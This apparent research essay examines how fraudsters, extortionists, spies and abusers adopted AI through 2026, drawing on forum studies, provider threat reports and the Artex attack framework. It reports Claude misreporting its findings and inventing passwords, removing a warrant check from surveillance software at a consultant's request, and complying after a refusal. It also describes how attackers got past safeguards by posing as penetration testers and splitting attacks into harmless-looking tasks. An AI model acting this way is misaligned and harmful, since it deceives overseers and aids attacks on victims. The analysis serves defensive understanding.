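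The crowding continued in 2026. Members would announce that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complain that they could not make money from it. Prices for software work fell. In one typical thread about personal finances, members mentioned taking low-paid manual jobs to supplement their income from fraud.

Low profits limit how many people find a scheme worth running, but they don't directly protect victims. In the invented example, the spammer's income stays the same while everyone else gets ten times as much junk. A fraudster who earns less from each victim may also contact more of them. So crowding is a reason to doubt that AI will make small-time criminals rich, but a much weaker reason to expect them to do less harm.

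### Safeguards as friction

Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards make a difference, even though users can get around many of them. They remarked that this was perhaps surprising in a paper otherwise critical of AI companies. Early on, forum members easily found jailbreaks for the main chatbots. From late 2024 they had more and more trouble, and a method that worked usually stopped working within days or a week. Some switched to downloadable models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model never changes, but these were slower and weaker and needed expensive hardware. In 2026, the methods that still worked on hosted models were increasingly elaborate.

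This matters less to criminals who stand to gain more. Suppose it takes $200 worth of someone's time each week to find a new jailbreak. A small-time scammer who makes $300 a week loses two-thirds of it, while an extortion group that expects a $500,000 ransom would hardly notice. Sellers of jailbroken access can spread the cost over many customers, but the provider can more easily spot and shut down a larger operation. Safeguards of this kind therefore work best against unskilled people and low-profit schemes run in bulk. Hughes and colleagues say that such safeguards cannot stop a determined attacker.

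The trade in fake nude images suggests that safeguards kept at least some unskilled people from making the images themselves. In 2023 a forum member offered to make them of any woman for $1 each, with a discount for bulk orders. Customers would have no reason to pay if they could easily do it themselves. Hughes and colleagues propose tracking these prices over time as a rough measure of how well safeguards work. They contrast this trade with early 2026, when the image generator in Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, let ordinary users make sexualised images of real people with no special effort.

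Criminals' complaints about jailbreaks show that safeguards annoy them, but not how much safeguards slow them down, because nobody can observe the same forums without safeguards for comparison. Safeguards also do little to stop criminals from using AI for ordinary programming, since a fraudster's request to a coding assistant for a customer database or a tidy website looks the same as a shopkeeper's.

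### Records that police can ask for

Privacy also constrains criminals, though they worry about incriminating themselves rather than about exposing customers' data to an AI company, as a bank would. The provider of a hosted model can see what users ask it, and police may be able to obtain the records.

Experienced members of the forums that Dupont and colleagues studied generally agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic actively helped the police. One told the others that whenever they opened a conversation with an AI, they should imagine they had "been summoned to the police station". Members were also wary of dark chatbots, because a service that promised anonymity to criminals could be a police trap.

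The companies' own figures show that the records exist and that governments request them increasingly often. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for July to December 2025 lists 75 requests for content, meaning what users typed or uploaded and what the model answered, up from 13 in the same months of 2024. OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of the 75 cases. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, along with 620 requests for other data, which can include names, email addresses and payment details. Anthropic received two requests for content in the second half of 2025 and provided data both times.

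These numbers are tiny compared with the number of users, and they cover investigations of every kind, not just computer crime. The forum members may also have overestimated how much the companies cooperate with the police. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) says the company will disclose data to governments only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or could cause serious injury. But criminals who believe their conversations are being read will be careful even if that belief is wrong.

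Criminals can keep their work private by running a downloadable model at home. Some forum members recommended this, while others told them it was hopeless for serious work. One XSS member claimed in June 2025 that a home-run model would never give anyone "even 1% of the speed, power and depth" of a commercial one. That was surely an exaggeration, but users do give up some performance for privacy. How much this matters depends on the task. Czybik and colleagues used downloadable models for privacy when they wrote their phishing emails, and the emails worked well enough, so a scammer gives up little by doing the same. The loss is greater for someone who needs the most capable model available.

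Fear of surveillance did not keep criminals away from hosted models. Of the 61 threads that discussed legal AI products, 32 mentioned ChatGPT, more than any other product. Worries about secrecy made up only about 3% of the material that Dupont and colleagues classified, compared with about 9% for doubts about AI's usefulness. Worries about secrecy probably affect what criminals ask a hosted model more than whether they use one. Secrecy also matters less to criminals in countries whose police don't cooperate with American investigators, although the provider can still close their accounts.

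### Hackers who look down on AI

Some hackers avoid AI because they think using it is cheating. Underground hacker culture has long admired technical skill and looked down on "skids" (script kiddies), who run other people's tools without understanding them. On coding forums, members now claim to recognise AI-written code by its style, and Hughes and colleagues found that using AI there remained a controversial breach of the community's values. Dupont and colleagues quote one member who wrote, "Use a crutch if you can't walk on your own. I can run." Another member, advertising a program for sale, stressed that AI had not written it.

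Members also worried that AI would weaken their own skills. One who had used coding assistants for routine work found that his skills declined quickly, because that work had kept them sharp. He thought vibe coding was fine for anyone who only wanted to turn out scams and did not care about quality.

Even the coders have no settled rule about using AI. Some argue that it is acceptable for people who already know how to hack, which lets them use it and keep their status. Others may be protecting their income. One member who had argued that malicious software needs human originality added that he was probably just defending his job, and that AI might already be better than most of them. Few people rejected AI outright in the threads that Dupont and colleagues read.

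The fraud forums have no such norm. Like small-time marketers, their members discuss traffic, sales figures and advertising, and they rarely discuss the craft of hacking. Nobody there loses face by letting a machine write the messages. The norm therefore restrains hackers who take pride in their code, but it doesn't protect the far larger number of people whom fraudsters target.

### Where fraudsters talk about AI

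Besides writing a convincing message, someone committing fraud has to obtain tools and stolen data, learn a method, forge documents, deceive a bank and launder the proceeds. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) looked at where AI comes up in discussions of these steps. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, dated February 2018 to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a dark-web forum similar to Reddit. They assigned each community to a stage of fraud and searched for 32 AI-related terms, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake".

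| Stage | What members discuss | Mentions of AI | Share of posts and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen payment cards | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods and refund scams | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Defrauding banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Laundering the money | 5 | 0.04% |

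Of the 1,102 mentions, 62% came from one community about hacking, and only eight came from the execution and extraction stages combined. The first mention in execution was in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in extraction was in February 2025, 27 months after the release.

Part of the contrast arises because the two communities about banks and laundering are small. If their members had mentioned AI as often as members of the other communities, excluding hacking, they would have produced about 25 mentions instead of eight. That is still a clear difference, but much smaller than the gap between eight and 1,102. The delay in execution could easily be chance. If three mentions fell at random in the three years or so after ChatGPT's release, the first would come 18 months or more into that period about one time in eight. Chance is a much less likely explanation for extraction,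 where all five mentions came more than two years after the release.

Forum mentions are also an imperfect measure of use. A fraudster who has a chatbot draft what to say to a bank's helpline has no particular reason to announce it in a forum about banks. Sundriyal and colleagues leave open whether AI is of little use at the late stages, whether it just takes longer to reach them, or whether people at those stages don't discuss their work in semi-public places.

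Some evidence supports the first explanation. Posts about laundering drew more replies than posts about any other stage, typically four each. The researchers suggest that this may be because every case is different and a mistake can get accounts frozen or leave a trail for the police. Advice on laundering depends on which banks, middlemen and exchanges are available that month, and a text generator is unlikely to have that information. If laundering is what limits fraudsters, better phishing emails will increase the amount of stolen money waiting to be laundered.

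### What the forums leave out

Anyone can join the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied. Closed groups, large criminal organisations and state agencies mostly talk elsewhere, and their members may have more skill, money and discipline than the average forum user. Dupont and colleagues included some more exclusive forums and still found mostly curiosity and experimentation in the first half of 2025. But they warn that some forum users are undercover analysts, and that criminals may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves.

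Hughes and colleagues argue that forum members would be unlikely to keep quiet about AI hacking methods that worked. On these forums, a method that works is normally sold as a tool, a guide or a paid service, and anyone who could prove that AI had made them a better hacker would gain money and status. The researchers found no such market for AI hacking tools, which suggests that there was not much to sell. This argument is persuasive for ordinary forum members but not for intelligence services, which don't want to sell their methods or gain status on a forum.

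People can also stop discussing a method because it works. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues think this happened because the method had matured and people no longer needed to ask about it. This probably doesn't explain most forum members' silence about AI-assisted hacking. Before discussion of AI-written articles declined, people shared methods and reported results, and the researchers saw no equivalent for hacking.

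Leaked internal chats from the ransomware gang BlackBasta show members discussing ChatGPT for phishing, debugging their software and checking stolen email addresses, according to RUSI. The same mundane uses appear on open forums, though one gang can't represent all closed groups.

The forum threads end in July 2026. The NCSC has since reported a rise in AI-driven attacks that began about two months later, so the threads cannot show whether the people behind those attacks had overcome these obstacles or had never been on the forums.

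## Do spies, organised criminals, fraudsters and abusers take up AI at different speeds?

Most of what outsiders know about how spies and the larger extortion gangs use AI comes from the companies that provide the models. These companies can read suspicious users' requests and sometimes work out who the users are. Security companies also report what they find when they investigate break-ins.

### Spies

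State-linked hackers tried chatbots early, mostly for routine work. In February 2024, fifteen months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used the models to research targets, translate documents, draft phishing messages and debug scripts. OpenAI thought the models gave them little that they couldn't get from ordinary tools.

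By September 2025, one group was using an AI agent to carry out most of a hacking operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the operation, which the company attributes to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

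The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, together with freely available security-testing tools. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the hackers told it that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. An attack went roughly like this:

1. A person chose the target.
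2. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested an exploit.
3. A person reviewed the results and approved the break-in.
4. Claude collected passwords, tried them on other machines and sorted the data it found by intelligence value.
5. A person approved what to steal.

Anthropic estimated from the number and timing of requests that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. AI's share was even higher when measured in hours. In the company's example of a single exploit, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes, or about 3–4% of the total time. But the person spent those minutes deciding whether to break in, so neither figure measures how much the operation depended on people.

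Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The hackers had to check everything it told them, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic had not published any indicators of compromise, the network addresses and file names that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had first given the speed as thousands of requests per second instead of several. Several per second is too fast for a person but slow for an ordinary network scanner, so the speed shows little except that the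 attack was automated.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has less of a problem with missing indicators, since it gives domain names, network addresses and names of malicious programs for several cases. Its main espionage case concerns a Russian-speaking operator whom the company connects to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Whenever a security product detected the operator's malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Microsoft had described one of the operator's methods, an attack on hotel guests through the Wi-Fi, two months earlier. Microsoft's description supports Anthropic's account of the method, but not its account of how much of the work AI did.

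Google's reports suggest a similar progression. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware, already in use, that relied on AI to change its behaviour while running. The following February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) emphasised productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was writing about industrial-scale use. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first attacker the company had found with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw for which no patch exists yet.)

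Google's findings do not show spies clearly ahead of criminals in adopting AI. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covers Google's September findings that criminals and state-sponsored groups were both using AI to automate and scale up attacks. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers moving from simple prompts to autonomous teams of agents. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one such system had exploited flaws without human input.

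State agencies have also adopted AI for surveillance, where it may have changed their work more than it has in hacking. Anthropic describes a Chinese unit that collects intelligence on religious groups. The unit once had many teams of analysts, but a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month. Propaganda has been less successful. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but most of the articles Anthropic examined drew little visible response from real readers.

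### Extortionists

Extortionists may have adopted coding agents slightly before spies did. Anthropic first offered Claude Code in February 2025, and in June the company found a criminal using it to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. This person, who apparently worked alone, sometimes demanded more than $500,000 not to publish the data. Anthropic found this case about four months after the tool's release and the Chinese espionage group after about seven. This is only suggestive evidence, because it rests on one case of each kind and on when Anthropic noticed them. The extortionist also directed the agent more closely than the spies did.

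A year later, criminals were giving agents much more freedom. Anthropic studied several operators it suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a loose collective that steals companies' data and threatens to leak it. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same operator then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.

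Some of these people were careless. The one who searched the apps left a server's address and several passwords exposed. This would be a serious failure for a spy, but it didn't stop the thefts. According to CyberInsider, Google found another financially motivated attacker who moved at a comparable speed, using a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours.

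Companies report more about stolen data than about criminals' income. A Russian-speaking criminal in the 2026 cases took about 26 gigabytes from one victim and demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, but the demand doesn't show whether the victim paid. If extortionists already have more victims than they can handle, as Lyne and MacColl suspect, faster theft may not make them much richer.

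### Fraudsters

Fraudsters have used AI most where they need many conversations. A China-based app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users bought coins in the app to pay for messages, so the studio made money by keeping conversations going.

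The studio still hired people for some tasks. It mixed gig workers into the same feed, about one for every three AI personas, to make live video calls and follow users on social media. Their job was partly to reassure customers who had begun to suspect they were talking to a machine. Even the gig workers usually chose from replies that another model suggested.

Video deepfakes, which imitate a real person's face and voice, were already good enough for some frauds. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes. A call that might bring in that much is worth a lot of preparation. The dating studio needed thousands of casual calls that would each bring in very little, and it presumably found gig workers cheaper or more reliable.

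Nobody knows how typical these cases are. Bengio and colleagues consider AI-assisted scams and blackmail well documented, but found little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

### Abusers and extremists

People who make sexual images of children adopted AI quickly once they could run image generators at home. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, found that users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under British law. Video followed when the tools improved, and the IWF found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

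These counts depend on where analysts look, and a ban or a new forum can change them even if people produce the same amount. But an increase from 13 to 3,440 is too large to come mainly from where analysts looked. This is probably the clearest case of attackers adopting a new capability almost as soon as it worked.

Attackers can abuse personal records as well as images. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for political reasons, used Claude to attack European parties, media outlets and think tanks. Anthropic found that this one person had gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist then built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people connected with a political movement. It combined the newly stolen data with tens of millions of older records, including national health identifiers. A company would need a legal basis to combine these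 records and probably couldn't find one, but that requirement didn't stop the hacktivist.

There is little evidence about how violent extremists use AI. In 2023 Tech Against Terrorism said it had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from extremist channels, which it regarded as early experiments. Most of the other evidence comes from individual cases. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in California, and American prosecutors said he had asked an AI chatbot about explosives. Such cases show that some attackers consult chatbots, but not whether the answers helped them.

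Terrorism is not one of the seven areas of harm that Anthropic covers. In the closest case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired one and, within hours, asked Claude why it had failed. The Houthi movement controls most of northern Yemen, but Anthropic did not name an organisation, so the case may involve armed forces rather than extremists.

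### What the companies can see

Each company sees mainly its own users. The dating studio used models from several providers for different jobs, so each provider would have seen only part of the scheme. The companies try to fill these gaps by exchanging tips. For example, OpenAI's warning about a political operator in Kenya led Anthropic to find the same operator among its own users. But nobody can monitor a downloaded model on a private computer, so people who make abuse images at home hardly appear in these reports. Some attackers may therefore look faster or slower to take up AI than others depending on whether their model's provider investigates misuse.

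Published cases are also unrepresentative of the cases that companies find. Anthropic warned that its 2026 cases were the most notable and novel activity it had seen, not typical misuse. They would not include a beginner who spent a week failing to get anything useful. This may explain much of the disagreement with the forum research, in which Hughes and colleagues mostly read about people like that beginner. Anthropic has also published an analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This is a much better basis for comparison than a few striking cases, though it still leaves out everyone who was not caught.

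The companies also have something to gain. An account of good monitoring defeating a spy makes the model look powerful and the company look responsible, and it may help the company argue for the rules it wants from governments. After the 2026 report, The National (2026) quoted a user on X who complained that nobody could verify Anthropic's claims. The complaint is fair about the share of the work that AI did, which only the provider can measure, but less fair about the victims and servers, which other investigators can check.

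Some of the details are believable because they embarrass Anthropic, and a company that only wanted to advertise would probably have left them out. Anthropic admitted that Claude refused one Chinese request for a report on suppressing unrest but complied when the user asked again. Claude also helped Iranian users build surveillance software while refusing their more explicit requests.

### Rules about whom to attack

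Some criminal groups publish rules limiting their attacks. In 2020 the ransomware group DarkSide promised not to attack hospitals, schools, charities or governments. LockBit, another ransomware group, told the affiliates who used its software not to lock hospitals' files where this could kill patients, but allowed them to steal those hospitals' data. When an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in Toronto in December 2022, LockBit apologised and gave the hospital the key to unlock its files. Many Russian-speaking groups also forbid attacks on Russia and its neighbours, probably more to avoid trouble with the local police than for moral reasons.

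These rules can affect who gets hurt. After the FBI disrupted the ransomware group BlackCat in December 2023, its administrator lifted most of the group's restrictions and encouraged affiliates to attack hospitals. American agencies found that health care organisations made up the largest group among the nearly 70 victims whose data BlackCat leaked over the next two months. But none of these rules stopped members from using AI to break in.

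State agencies may be subject to domestic law. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 generally requires an intelligence agency to get a warrant before it hacks someone's equipment. A minister issues the warrant and a judicial commissioner has to approve it. The warrant must describe the equipment and what the agency may do. These rules don't prohibit AI, but they make it harder to use an AI agent that chooses for itself which machine to enter next, because it might go beyond the warrant.

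The same problem could arise for gangs that have rules about whom they attack. An agent that tries thousands of stolen passwords may not identify which ones belong to a hospital, and Anthropic observed that operators often do not understand the networks their agents enter. A gang that took its rules seriously would have to check each victim first, much as a defender has to check each action, while a gang that ignored them could skip the checks. So as AI tools start choosing targets, a gang's rules about targets can also limit how it uses those tools.

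A case from Mali shows what can happen when a state customer doesn't want the limit. According to Anthropic, a consultant who probably worked with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Removing the check saved time on every later search, because an official could get a dossier without waiting for a judge. It cannot have saved much programming time, since the check was a small piece of the software.

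Chinese and Russian operators used Claude even though an American company can read what they type into it, a risk that spies might be expected to take more seriously than other attackers. Using a domestic supplier did not guarantee secrecy either. Anthropic found that the Chinese developer Moonshot had secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers, probably connected with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance camera records of a person under observation.

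### Scruples and speed

If scruples were the main thing that slowed adoption, the groups with the fewest scruples should have adopted AI first. The table compares each group's scruples with the date its use of AI was documented. The judgements about scruples are rough, and the use may have begun long before the date shown.

| Kind of attacker | Scruples or rules | Early documented use | Use since then |
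|---|---|---|---|
| State agencies under warrant laws | Strongest | Unknown | Company threat reports do not cover them |
| Hackers linked to China, Russia or Iran | Few limits on foreign targets, some need for secrecy | Chatbots by February 2024 | Agents do most of the work in some operations |
| Extortionists | Some lists of forbidden victims, unevenly kept | Coding agent by June 2025 | Agents do most of the work in some thefts |
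| Fraudsters | Very weak | AI text in bulk schemes by 2024 | Thousands of automated personas |
| Makers of child abuse images | Very weak, but strong fear of police | Thousands of images in 2023 | Thousands of videos in 2025 |
| Violent extremists | Very weak about violence | Propaganda experiments by 2023 | Scattered cases |

Makers of abuse images fit the hypothesis that attackers with fewer constraints adopt AI faster well, and fraudsters fit it reasonably well. Extremists don't fit it, because they are willing to kill people but have apparently done less with AI than spies or extortionists, unless investigators are missing most of what they do. State-linked hackers were among the first to try chatbots, although they belong to or work for bureaucracies.

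In the first row, the hypothesis predicts that agencies with strong legal limits adopt AI more slowly than other spies, but nobody outside the agencies can check. An American or British agency can buy access to a model as a customer, keep its operations secret and never appear in a report on misuse. Without that comparison, the other rows mostly compare groups with weak scruples to one another, so the large differences in what they do with AI must come from something other than scruples.

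### Money, skill and failure

Attackers' budgets explain less of the difference in speed than one might expect, because attackers steal access to AI. The hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on other people's access keys. A ShinyHunters operator used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others, so the victim paid for the computing. The supply of stolen access is limited, however, and theft seems to have made expensive models affordable but not free. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026.

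Anthropic and the forum researchers seem to disagree about skill. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* quotes the company's view that sophistication is no longer "a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Anthropic's evidence from banned accounts supports a narrower conclusion, because high-risk users differed from low-risk ones in orchestration (getting AI to carry out many steps of an attack together) rather than in technical skill. Orchestration is also a skill, and not everyone in the striking cases was a beginner. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group were computing students, and one of them had interned at a security company.

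Spies also still had resources that smaller attackers lacked. The Russian operator had a set of iPhone exploits and spent days reconstructing the design of a drone's vision system from stolen files. An extortionist would have little use for that kind of information. AI may have made break-ins by spies and criminals look alike, while the two still differ greatly in what they can do with the results.

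Tolerance of failure fits more of the cases. A person making images can simply discard a bad one, and a dating app loses one customer if a persona says something strange. An extortionist whose agent fails at one company can try another. Spies ought to be more cautious, since a failed attack can expose them, but the Chinese group sent an error-prone agent against about 30 organisations. If a "handful" of successes means five, it succeeded against about one target in six. The group limited the damage from errors by having people check the results, as a careful defender would. Even so, the attack lasted long enough for Anthropic to detect it.

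Earlier automation partly explains how quickly fraudsters took up AI. People who ran spam websites and fake accounts already relied on scripts, so AI replaced only one component. Hughes and colleagues point out that much of what limits criminal businesses is boring work, such as administration and dealing with customers. Earlier automation less clearly explains the dating studio, which used Claude to build its apps in the first place. It is a poor explanation for abuse images, because nobody had been producing them automatically on that scale, and the tool did the whole job without the user having to fit it into another process.

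### Horowitz's theory of adoption

The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a way to combine some of these explanations. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that whether armed forces and armed groups adopt a major innovation depends on how much it costs and how much they have to change to use it. The cost depends partly on whether the technology is available commercially or only from military suppliers. Change is harder for organisations that are older, have a fixed idea of their main task or spend little on experiments.

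The theory predicts that rich, established powers do best when an innovation costs a lot of money but requires little reorganisation, and that younger groups adopt first when it is cheap but disruptive. Horowitz's example of the latter is suicide bombing, which costs little but changes how a group recruits, trains and plans. Old groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque separatist group ETA never adopted it, while many newer groups did. Scruples or fear of losing supporters might also explain this pattern, so even Horowitz's example does not fully separate these motives from the difficulty of reorganising.

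Under the theory, a chatbot and a team of AI agents are different innovations. A chatbot costs almost nothing and requires no reorganisation, so the theory predicts that almost everyone will try it early, as spies, criminals and extremists did. Teams of agents require more organisation, because someone has to decide which steps to hand over, who checks the results and who may approve an attack. A person working alone can settle these questions quickly, which is consistent with the lone extortionist's slight lead over the Chinese espionage group and with the hacktivist who did what would once have taken a team.

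Not all state agencies have been as slow as the theory might suggest. Within a few years of ChatGPT's release, one local state security bureau in China wrote a manual on using AI for its daily surveillance briefings, including what to tell the model about its role. This is the kind of organisational change Horowitz had in mind. Iran looks closer to the theory. Anthropic found two security units there, with no staff or code in common, each using Claude to solve the same problems with a shared government database.

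The theory also suggests how the order might change. If the best models become much more expensive to run, or the price of stolen access keeps rising, the advantage should move back towards states and rich gangs. If agents become cheap and start organising their own work, having a large organisation will matter less, and lone attackers who now consult a chatbot could begin to run whole campaigns.

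## How soon do attackers use the tools and patches that defenders publish?

Security professionals publish hacking tools so that organisations can test their own defences, and software makers publish patches to repair flaws in their programs. Attackers can download the tools and use them against other people's networks, and they can study a patch to work out which flaw it repairs. Because this saves them some work, they can start using a tool or patch very soon after it is published.

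### Testing tools before AI

In a penetration test, an organisation lets security specialists attack its systems and report how they got in. In 2003 the researcher H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free framework with ready-made exploits, which saved both testers and criminals from writing their own. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program first sold in 2012, lets testers imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. Its makers vetted customers, but criminals passed around pirated copies, and many ransomware gangs came to rely on them.

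Fortra, which now owns Cobalt Strike, has had some success against pirated copies. In 2023 Fortra and Microsoft obtained a US court order against servers running them. In a police operation in 2024, hosting companies took down 593 of the 690 internet addresses that investigators had flagged. Fortra said in 2025 that it was seeing 80% fewer unauthorised copies than two years earlier, but this is the company's own figure, and some of the criminals had presumably switched to other tools.

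In 2020 Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, matched 129 openly published hacking tools to the groups that had used them. The users ranged from petty criminals to state-backed hackers. Attackers rarely adopted tools that were hard to understand, even powerful ones, so Litvak suggested that developers could discourage misuse by making their tools more complicated.

### How soon attackers took up Artex

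Agentic offensive frameworks, which let an AI model run hacking tools by itself, are much easier to use. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents scan the target, try to break in, and use the results to decide what to try next. Artex, the framework that attracted the most attention in autumn 2026, doesn't include a model, so the operator connects one. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub and said it was for authorised security testing.

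In an alert issued on 13 November 2026, the FBI dates the release of Artex to July 2026 and its misuse to "at least August" (reproduced in Salina Post, *FBI warning*, 2026). The lag was therefore between a day and two months. The FBI also says that Artex collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) within ten weeks. If those ten weeks ended on 8 October, when the developer removed the code, the release was around 30 July and the lag was about a month at most. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) puts the release in August instead.

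The lag is much longer if it is measured from when attackers first had the capability instead of from when the tool was published. In September 2025, the Chinese espionage group that Anthropic caught was already using AI agents to do most of the work in its intrusions, but it had built its own software to direct them. About ten months later, Artex offered something similar to people who could not have built it themselves. Artex was not the first public framework of this kind, since at least two others, PentAGI and Cairn, were online before June 2026.

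Few people used Artex at first. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that fewer than 10 new Artex consoles, the web pages from which operators control the software, appeared each week in August. After the developer removed the code, 900 to 1,300 appeared each week. The researchers found 8,427 consoles between June and 24 November, of which 7,596 appeared after the removal. They counted only consoles that anyone on the internet could see.

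Most of these consoles may not belong to attackers. Researchers and red teams run many of them, and the count includes a console twice if it moves to a new internet address. Half of the consoles stayed reachable for no more than eight days, and about 4,200 were online in the last week of the count. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* covers an earlier count of more than 1,400 consoles. At least a tenth of those, or about 140, looked suspicious because they ran alongside other malicious tools, although red teams use some of the same tools as criminals.

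Removing the code clearly failed to stop it from spreading. The Hacker News treats the removal as having backfired, and it may have, because someone posted an English translation the same day and GitHub users had made more than 6,900 copies of it by 24 November. But the developer removed the code because of reports that attackers were using it, and those reports would have attracted new users anyway. Fortra could go to court to protect a product it sold, whereas the developer of Artex had given the code away, and every copy works without the original.

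### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

The NCSC's post of 24 November 2026 is the most informative official account of what attackers did with these frameworks. Martin reports that organisations in several sectors had told the agency about such attacks, and that Artex came up most often. The agency also named Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. It said attacks cost less largely because the frameworks are widely available and attackers can use cheap, capable open models or buy access to hosted ones from illegal resellers.

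The attacks described earlier were fast and cheap, but they were easy to detect, and largely preventable because they relied on known kinds of weakness. The agents learned from their failures immediately, and the NCSC warned that later frameworks might be harder to detect if their makers prioritized stealth.

Noise matters less if the attack is over before anyone responds. The FBI reported in its November alert that some intruders took under three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, which gives control over much of a system. The victims included South Korean financial institutions, from which attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. In another case, attackers compromised customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. According to Greig, Microsoft attributed this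 attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state.

Spies and criminals both took up Artex, a free tool, within about three months of its release. In October the security company CrowdStrike described an espionage group using it with DeepSeek and another commercial model, in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). The FBI found that attackers mostly connected Artex to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These were cheap and capable enough, and had no visible safeguards when the operator presented the attack as a penetration test. Amazon found attackers using stolen access keys to pay for AI models, which then searched for more keys to steal.

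The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October, two weeks after the original Artex code disappeared from GitHub. A spokesman called it an "AI-generated cybercampaign" and said the Commission had temporarily taken down several applications as a precaution, according to *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026). *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days. The Commission did not name the tool, but the news outlet Politico reported that the EU institutions' own incident team had identified it as Artex.

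Japan has the best data, though it covers breaches of all kinds. According to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), companies there reported 303 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in September, about 10 a day, and 830 in the first 16 days of October, about 52 a day. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so the true number of breaches was higher.

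Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that AI tools probably helped with many of the breaches, but the regulator's figures do not separate AI-assisted breaches from the rest. One break-in at a cloud provider can also lead many of its customers to file reports, so reports can rise faster than attacks. Artex might explain part of the jump in October, but the increase began before most attackers could have had it. Monthly reports had already passed 200 in July, about twice the average for the previous financial year.

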